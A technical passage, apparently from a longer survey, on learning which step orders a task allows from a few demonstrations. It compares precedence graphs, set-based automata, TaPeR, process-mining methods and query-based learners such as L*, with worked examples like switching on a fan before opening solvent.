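In all five demonstrations, a laboratory robot switches on an extractor fan before opening a bottle of solvent. Waiting for the fan takes a minute, so keeping this constraint when it is unnecessary would waste 1,000 minutes over 1,000 runs. Dropping it when it is necessary could cause a fire that loses the laboratory 10,000 minutes of work. With p = 0.3 again, the expected loss is 0.7 × 1,000 = 700 minutes for keeping the constraint and 0.3 × 10,000 = 3,000 minutes for dropping it. The learner should keep the constraint whenever p is above about 9%. Noticing the error after the first failure does not help, because the fire has already happened.

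Shah and colleagues write that extra orders over-constrain a task but do not cause incorrect behaviour. That is true for the fan, as long as the robot can always switch it on first. But on the swapped line, an unnecessary order could make the reward impossible to earn, and C_keep would have to include the value of the whole task.

By the same figures, the best choice without asking a person has an expected loss of 42 steps for the bridge and 700 minutes for the fan. A reliable answer would remove that loss, so the question about the fan is worth far more of someone's time.

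## How can order freedom be learned from a few demonstrations?

The number of demonstrations a learner needs depends on what it records from them. If it stores whole sequences, it needs to see every valid order. If it records only which step came before which, two runs can be enough, provided the task is a partial order.

### 120, 30 or 2 demonstrations

In the earlier example of five interchangeable steps, a to e, suppose the demonstrator can choose which of the 120 valid orders to show.

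A learner that stores whole sequences, as an unmerged prefix tree does, needs all 120.

If each state stands for the set of steps finished so far, the learner needs to see every transition between these sets.

| Steps finished | Number of sets | Possible next steps for each | Transitions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | 30 |
| 3 | 10 | 2 | 20 |
| 4 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

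The middle row sets the minimum of 30 demonstrations, and 30 well-chosen ones are enough. By a theorem that Robert Dilworth proved in 1950, the number of runs needed to cover every transition equals the size of the largest group of transitions in which no two can occur in the same run. In a randomly chosen order, each transition occurs with probability at least 1/30. At most one member of such a group can occur, so their probabilities add up to at most 1, and the group has at most 30 members.

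A learner that stores only pairwise precedence needs just two demonstrations, because edcba contradicts all ten constraints that the learner takes from abcde.

| Interchangeable steps | Whole sequences | Sets of finished steps | Pairwise precedence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | 24 | 12 | 2 |
| 5 | 120 | 30 | 2 |
| 8 | 40,320 | 280 | 2 |
| 10 | 3,628,800 | 1,260 | 2 |

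With three steps, tracking the set of completed steps takes as many demonstrations as tracking their sequence, and with ten it still takes more than a thousand. These are minimums for a demonstrator who chooses the runs perfectly, and a random or habitual demonstrator needs more, as the earlier sampling arithmetic showed.

The precedence learner needs fewer demonstrations because it assumes that if two steps can swap places in one run, they can swap in any run, as long as the other constraints hold. Given only abcde and edcba, it also accepts the 118 orders that nobody demonstrated. The set-based automaton accepts only the two demonstrated orders, because their runs share no states except the first and the last.

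To give rewards, the learner still has to turn its constraints into an automaton. It creates a state for each set of steps that includes everything its members depend on, and adds a transition for each remaining step whose predecessors are all in the set. For the iron bridge, the constraints w ≺ f and i ≺ f give the five-state free-order automaton. For five steps that can occur in any order, two demonstrations are enough to derive an automaton with 32 states.

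### Order dimension

In 1941 Ben Dushnik and Edwin Miller defined the dimension of a partial order as the smallest number of complete orders whose shared constraints are exactly those of the partial order. This is also the smallest number of demonstrations from which a precedence learner can recover the task. A fixed order has dimension 1. Five steps that can be done in any order have dimension 2, and so does the iron bridge task, which the learner can recover from the demonstrations wif and iwf.

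Some tasks need more than two demonstrations. Suppose a painter fetches red, yellow and blue paint and mixes orange from red and yellow, green from yellow and blue, and purple from red and blue. The painter can mix orange before fetching blue, green before fetching red, or purple before fetching yellow, but only one of these in any run. If orange comes before blue, so do red and yellow, and green and purple have to wait for blue. So each demonstration can show only one of the three freedoms, and the dimension is 3. No task with fewer than six steps has a dimension above 2. Toshio Hiraguchi proved in 1951 that a partial order on n steps, with n at least 4, has a dimension of at most n/2, so five demonstrations can always teach a ten-step task.

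The number of demonstrations needed also depends on which orders they show. If the task is to build two stacks of two blocks, two runs are enough when one completes stack 1 before starting stack 2 and the other does the reverse. If the first run instead places both bottom blocks and then both top blocks, the learner needs at least two more. A single further run can't contradict every needless constraint from the first, because it would have to finish each stack before starting the other.

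### Sets of finished sub-goals on a robot arm

The stacking task is the one on which Baert and colleagues tested their set-based automaton. Their robot starts with camera data, so the method has to find the events before it can learn their order:

1. For each object, it collects the positions from every moment of every demonstration and groups nearby positions into clusters. The clustering algorithm, DBSCAN, does not need to know the number of clusters in advance.
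2. It discards clusters that overlap with the starting positions. Each remaining cluster, described by a centre and a radius, becomes a sub-goal, such as "red block at the left corner".
3. It goes through each demonstration and writes down a sub-goal the first time the object comes within the radius. It never records the same sub-goal twice.
4. It follows each sequence through the automaton, adding one sub-goal at a time to the set of finished ones. If the automaton already has a state for the new set, the transition leads there. Otherwise, the method creates a state.
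5. It marks the last state of each demonstration as accepting and calculates the transition probabilities.

Given three runs of wif and one of iwf, the automaton accepts both orders and assigns probability 3/4 to starting with wood and 1/4 to starting with iron.

In the robot test, a camera on the arm recorded the nine demonstrations. An automaton for the six valid orders has nine states and 12 transitions, and four well-chosen demonstrations can cover every transition. A prefix tree would need demonstrations of all six orders.

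The arm planned to follow the most probable order, but at the second sub-goal the camera could not find the yellow block. The arm then replanned twice, each time from its current state and using only sub-goals whose blocks were visible. An automaton that accepted only the planned order would have left the arm waiting for the yellow block.

Because the method records each sub-goal only once, it can't learn a task that requires the same step twice, such as wiping a table before and after assembling something on it. It also assumes that the set of finished steps determines what may come next. In the earlier example with abcd and badc, the automaton would accept too many orders if c were valid only after ab and d only after ba.

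### What counts as the same state

Researchers in process mining, who reconstruct procedures from an organisation's event logs, treat this choice of state as a setting the user adjusts. Van der Aalst, Rubin and colleagues (2010), in *Process Mining*, describe a too-narrow model as overfitting and a too-broad one as underfitting, and argue that the analyst should be able to control the balance. Some generalisation is necessary because, in a hospital log covering several years, nearly every patient has a sequence of events that no other patient shares, so a model that allows only the recorded sequences would exclude most new patients.

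The first step in their method is to choose whether a run's past, its future or both identify its state. The analyst can simplify that information in several ways. *Time and Activity Sequence Prediction of Business Process Instances* (2016) uses the same scheme, with a function that maps the beginning of each trace to a state. If the state depends on the past, it can be the full sequence of events, a multiset recording how often each event occurred, or a set recording only which events occurred.

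The difference matters when events repeat. Suppose a larger bridge needs two pieces of wood and one of iron, and the only demonstration is wwif.

| The state records | State after w, w | Runs the automaton accepts |
|---|---|---|
| The sequence | ⟨w, w⟩ | wwif |
| The multiset | two w | wwif |
| The set | {w} | wif, wwif, wwwif and so on |

With sets, the second piece of wood doesn't change the state, so the transition on w becomes a loop, and the automaton also rewards an agent that has collected only one piece. With multisets, the automaton counts the wood correctly. For a bridge that needs only one piece of wood, sets would work better, because an agent that picks up extra wood should still earn the reward, and the automaton learns this from one run. A later demonstration, wiwf, reaches the same multiset as wwif just before the factory, so a multiset learner merges the two runs at that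 point, but it accepts iwwf only after a demonstration of that order.

The state can also be much coarser. Van der Aalst and colleagues applied the method to a Dutch municipality's log of 1,982 objections to property valuations, with 12,726 events. When the state was the full sequence, the model was too tangled to read. When the state was only the last activity, the model was small and still reproduced the log, but it also allowed runs that had never occurred. Given wif and iwf, an automaton whose state records only the last event also accepts wf, the same error that DeepSynth's algorithm makes when it checks only pairs of events. Simplifying a diagram makes it easier for people to read, but an automaton that gives rewards also has to exclude runs that skip a step.

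The α-algorithm, from process mining, needs less data than methods based on sequences or sets. It assumes that if one activity can directly follow another, the log contains at least one example. Ten activities that can happen in any order form 10 × 9 = 90 ordered pairs of neighbours. Each run shows nine of these pairs, so ten well-chosen runs can cover them all. Five free steps form 20 pairs, which take at least five runs to show. In process mining, as in the table of free steps above, a learner that assumes more about the task needs less data.

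### Precedence graphs from 2007 onwards

The rule that two runs can be enough comes from robotics. Pardowitz, Knoop and colleagues (2007), in *Incremental Learning of Tasks From User Demonstrations, Past Experiences, and Vocal Comments*, represented household tasks as precedence graphs, in which an arrow from one step to another means that the first must be complete before the second starts. Their learner begins with every constraint in the first demonstration and keeps only those that also hold in each later one:

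Rₘ₊₁ = Rₘ ∩ R(Dₘ₊₁)

Here Rₘ is the set of constraints after m demonstrations, and R(Dₘ₊₁) contains every "this before that" pair in the next demonstration. The result is always the strictest graph that allows all the demonstrations. Pardowitz and colleagues wanted a robot that could work after a single demonstration without breaking any real constraint and become more flexible later.

They taught the system to lay a table with a plate, a fork and a cup.

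| Demonstration | Order | Constraints left |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | plate, fork, cup | plate ≺ fork, plate ≺ cup, fork ≺ cup |
| 2 | plate, fork, cup | the same three |
| 3 | fork, plate, cup | plate ≺ cup, fork ≺ cup |
| 4 | cup, fork, plate | none |

The fourth demonstration is the reverse of the first, so these two alone would have been enough. The second added nothing.

A user who notices that the robot is too restricted can give another demonstration. They may not notice for a long time, because a robot that always starts with the plate still lays the table correctly. The restriction becomes visible only when something changes, for example when the plates are still in the dishwasher.

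The rule also requires the system to recognise that "putting down the fork" in one run is the same step as in another. Pardowitz and colleagues matched steps by their features, such as the objects involved and their positions before and after. Tasks with three to five objects had 250 to 300 features, most of them irrelevant, so the system gave more weight to features that recurred across demonstrations of the task or that the user mentioned aloud. A wrong match can permanently delete a real constraint, because the intersection can only remove constraints. Such errors make the learner less reliable as it sees more data. If the log reverses a given pair of steps in 1% of runs, the chance that a real constraint on that pair has disappeared is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or 18%, after 20 runs and 63% after 100.

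### TaPeR's evidence from objects

*TaPeR* (2026) replaces the hard rule with probabilities and adds evidence from the objects themselves. A step in TaPeR is the moment when someone picks up or releases an object. For each pair of steps, the method first computes a temporal probability from the n demonstrations that contain both, of which k have step x before step y:

T = 1 − I(½; 1 + k, 1 + n − k)

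Here I is the regularised incomplete beta function. T is the probability that x comes first more than half the time, assuming that every possible frequency of "x first" was equally likely before any demonstrations were seen. When x comes first in all n demonstrations, T is 1 − (½)ⁿ⁺¹, which gives 0.5 with no data, 0.75 after one demonstration, 0.94 after three and about 0.98 after five.

Five demonstrations with one exception give 0.89, a sensible estimate of which step usually comes first. But if the exception was a valid run, it proves that x does not have to come first.

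TaPeR then adjusts T using the objects involved:

- If y releases an object that x picked up, T stays as it is, since a person can't put down something they aren't holding. The same applies if x picks up a tool that the person uses to pick up something else in y, such as tongs for sausages.
- If x puts down an object that could guide where y puts another one, as a plate guides the fork, TaPeR multiplies T by an estimate of how relevant that object is. The estimate is high if the two objects end up in nearly the same relative position in every demonstration.
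- If there is no such link, TaPeR multiplies T by 0.05.

This last rule is mainly what keeps TaPeR from treating a demonstrator's habits as requirements. The first pruning stage deletes every arrow with a probability below 0.2, and the probability for a pair without a link can never exceed 0.05, so its arrow is always deleted. A demonstrator could chop apples before oranges in a thousand runs, and TaPeR would still treat the order as free if the steps share no objects.

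Demonstrators' habits can still create false constraints between linked objects. If every demonstrator puts down the plate first and the fork always lies just beside it, TaPeR learns that the plate must come first, although Pardowitz and colleagues' demonstrations show that a person can place the fork first and the plate next to it. When only one direction has evidence from objects, the adjustment for contradictory runs lowers that constraint's probability only from about 0.98 after five unanimous demonstrations to about 0.87 after four against one. This may explain why, as its researchers acknowledge, TaPeR benefits less from contradictory demonstrations than Pardowitz and colleagues' rule does.

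The final graph comes from repeated pruning:

1. Delete arrows with low probabilities. An arrow's probability is lower if a strong path through one or two other steps already connects the pair.
2. Break cycles by removing the weakest arrows. If several are equally weak, remove them all instead of picking one arbitrarily.
3. For each step, compare the incoming arrows and delete those much weaker than the strongest.
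4. Recalculate the probabilities and repeat until the graph stops changing.
5. Remove arrows that a longer path makes redundant, unless the direct arrow is stronger than that path.

Comparing incoming arrows could cause the opposite error when a step needs two things. If the evidence for "wood before factory" were much stronger than for "iron before factory", this stage would delete the iron constraint, and an agent could earn the reward without iron.

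### How well TaPeR recovers the graphs

The researchers tested TaPeR on 16 tasks of up to four steps from an existing dataset and on eight new tasks of up to 14 steps. The new tasks include grilling sausages with tongs and making three coffees to deliver on a tray. For each test, they drew two to seven demonstrations of a task and compared the learned graph with a correct one. They scored the match with F1, which combines the share of learned arrows that are correct with the share of correct arrows that the method found. F1 has a maximum of 1. The table gives the improvement over the same procedure using only the temporal probability.

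| Demonstrations | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long tasks, varied orders | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Long tasks, mostly similar orders | 11.3% | 10.9% | 14.0% | 13.3% |
| Short tasks | 5.5% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 8.1% |

Evidence from objects helped most when the researchers deliberately picked demonstrations with similar orders, the situation that produces fixed-order automata. There, TaPeR scored 0.92 and Pardowitz and colleagues' rule scored 0.82. On long tasks with varied orders, TaPeR did better with two or three demonstrations, but with more, the older rule's scores were higher and varied less. The researchers had made sure people performed these tasks in many different orders, so a few more demonstrations usually supplied the missing counterexamples.

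TaPeR was also less sensitive to mismatched steps than the older rule. When the researchers swapped similar events with a probability of 30%, TaPeR's score on the long tasks fell by 0.07, while the older rule's fell by 0.20. Pruning raised TaPeR's score on the long tasks from 0.81 after the first two stages to 0.95 after the full procedure. In a final test, a robot arm followed graphs learned from three tasks and carried out several valid orders, such as taking a cube to three places in any sequence.

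The F1 score counts arrows, though, so like Shah and colleagues' similarity measure it understates the harm of a single false constraint. The tests also suit the method, because the constraints in the tasks described mostly come from objects that a person has to hold, fill or place. The two steps in a rule such as "switch on the extractor fan before opening the solvent" may share no object. TaPeR would then drop the rule however many demonstrations followed it, making the automaton too broad where that error does the most harm.

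### What a single partial order cannot express

A precedence graph orders a fixed set of steps, so it can't describe a choice between sets. For example, an agent can complete the task "build a bridge" with either an iron or a rope bridge. A graph for this task could include all five steps (wood, iron, factory, grass and toolshed). If it requires every step, it rejects any agent that builds just one bridge. If it treats the steps as optional and checks only their order, it accepts wf (wood, then factory), because it doesn't require iron before the factory when the agent skips iron.

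Set-based states handle the choice. If some demonstrations finish {w, i, f} and others finish {w, g, t}, Baert and colleagues' algorithm gives the automaton two accepting states. One could combine the two ideas by grouping the demonstrations by the steps they contain and learning a separate partial order for each group. The bridge task would then need four demonstrations, two for each kind of bridge, which is as many as it takes to show all four valid orders. For two alternatives with five steps each that can be done in any order, it would take four demonstrations instead of 240. However, if a person picks up some grass on the way to an iron bridge, that demonstration forms a new group of its own, and the learner would again learn a fixed order for that group.

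A partial order also can't express "after wood or after iron", because every one of its constraints has to hold. It can't express the circular tour from the earlier example either, where both directions are valid but mixtures of them are not.

Successful runs can also cause a precedence learner to drop a real constraint. Opening the solvent without the fan usually causes no fire. If the solvent is opened before the fan is turned on in one of 50 recorded runs, and that run ends well, Pardowitz and colleagues' rule permanently deletes the constraint. The run was correctly labelled "successful", but the constraint was there to reduce the risk of fire. When such a mistake would be serious, the cost rule from the discussion of priors favours keeping the constraint until someone confirms that it is unnecessary.

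### Asking about the orders nobody has shown

A learner that can ask questions doesn't have to wait for the right demonstration. Suppose it has seen one run and assumes that the task is a partial order. It can then settle every pair of steps as follows:

1. Take the pairs in the demonstrated order, starting with direct neighbours and moving on to pairs further apart.
2. Skip a pair if the constraints found so far already connect it through a step in between.
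3. Otherwise, rearrange the run so that the two steps become neighbours. Any step between them that depends on the earlier one moves after both, and the rest move before both. The known constraints guarantee that the new run is still valid.
4. Ask whether the run would still count if the two steps swapped places. If it would, they are free. If not, the constraint is real.

For the iron bridge, starting from wif, the learner asks about iwf (yes), wfi (no) and ifw (no), and then knows the whole task. Each question settles whether order matters for one pair of steps, so five steps take at most ten questions and eight steps at most 28. No method can do much better in the worst case, because a given run of five steps is consistent with 357 partial orders. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the number left, so at least nine questions are necessary. If the five steps can be done in any order,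 a learner that begins by asking about the reverse order needs only one question.

A learner that doesn't assume a partial order needs more questions. Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, can learn any finite automaton from a teacher who answers two kinds of question: whether a given trace is valid, and whether a proposed automaton is correct. If the automaton is wrong, the teacher provides a trace that it misclassifies. For five free steps, each done exactly once, the automaton has 32 states plus a rejecting one, and L* has to ask about at least one trace for every combination of a state and an event. That makes at least 165 questions, more than the 120 valid orders, because L* also has to learn that unfinished runs and runs with repeated steps are invalid. A person would also find it hard to check a 33-state automaton by eye. Roy and Huang's learner, described earlier, asks fewer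 questions because it searches only short formulas.

Some learners observe an expert's behaviour instead of asking for a verdict. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, extended their earlier method to the case where even the labelling function is unknown. The learner still compares how an expert acts in the same cell after two different histories, but it now chooses which histories to compare:

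1. It finds many machines that fit the data so far and samples 50 to 200 of them.
2. It generates pairs of longer histories that end in the same cell and checks which of the sampled machines put both histories in the same state.
3. It queries the expert on the 250 pairs that divide the machines most evenly. If the expert behaves differently after the two histories, about half of the machines drop out.
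4. It repeats the process with histories that are one step longer until only one machine is left, apart from the names of its states and labels.

In a patrol task on a 16-cell grid, the search began with 1,152 candidates. With a sample of 200 machines, 96.6% of 30 trials found the correct one by the time the histories were 13 steps long, while a learner that picked its pairs at random still had 378 candidates on average. The comparisons used 0.15 GB of memory, compared with 24.8 GB for storing every informative pair of histories up to nine steps, and the search took about an hour instead of two.

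Both tasks that Shehab and colleagues tested have a fixed order, so the experiments don't show how the method handles free orders. In principle, the method suits free orders well. A demonstrator who always collects wood first never shows what happens when iron comes first, but the learner can check what the expert would do after collecting iron and then wood, which is the same test that the swapped line provided.

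The number of queries is the main obstacle. Extending histories from six steps to 13 takes seven rounds, or 1,750 pairs of histories. Shehab and colleagues assume that the expert's exact action probabilities are available, so each query is a simple lookup. If the expert were a person, the learner would have to estimate the probabilities from repeated behaviour. With the frequency test used by ALERGIA, detecting a difference of 20 percentage points takes about 185 observations after each history, or roughly 650,000 observed actions for the patrol task.

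| What the learner requests | Number of requests | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|
| A second demonstration in the reverse order | 1 for five free steps | One full run by a person |
| A verdict on an order, assuming a partial order | 1 to 10 for five free steps | A short answer, or a trial run if nobody knows |
| A verdict on any trace, as in L* | At least 165 for five free steps, plus checks of whole automata | A short answer for each trace, much more for an automaton |
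| The expert's behaviour after two histories | 1,750 pairs in the patrol task | A lookup in a simulation, or hundreds of observed actions |

A person can give a reliable verdict with little effort only if they already know the answer. Someone who has always switched on the fan first may say that this is necessary without having considered the alternative, and the learner would then record a habit as a requirement. A trial run avoids this problem for the bridge, where a failure wastes only a few steps. For the solvent, a trial run could cause the accident that the constraint might prevent, and even a run without an accident is weak evidence that the order does not matter.

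TaPeR suggests asking operators about the parts of the graph that seem unlikely given the data. That would catch a constraint that the demonstrations contradict but miss one that comes from habit, which looks very likely because every run satisfies it. For the errors discussed here, it is more useful to ask about constraints that every demonstration satisfies and that no object explains.
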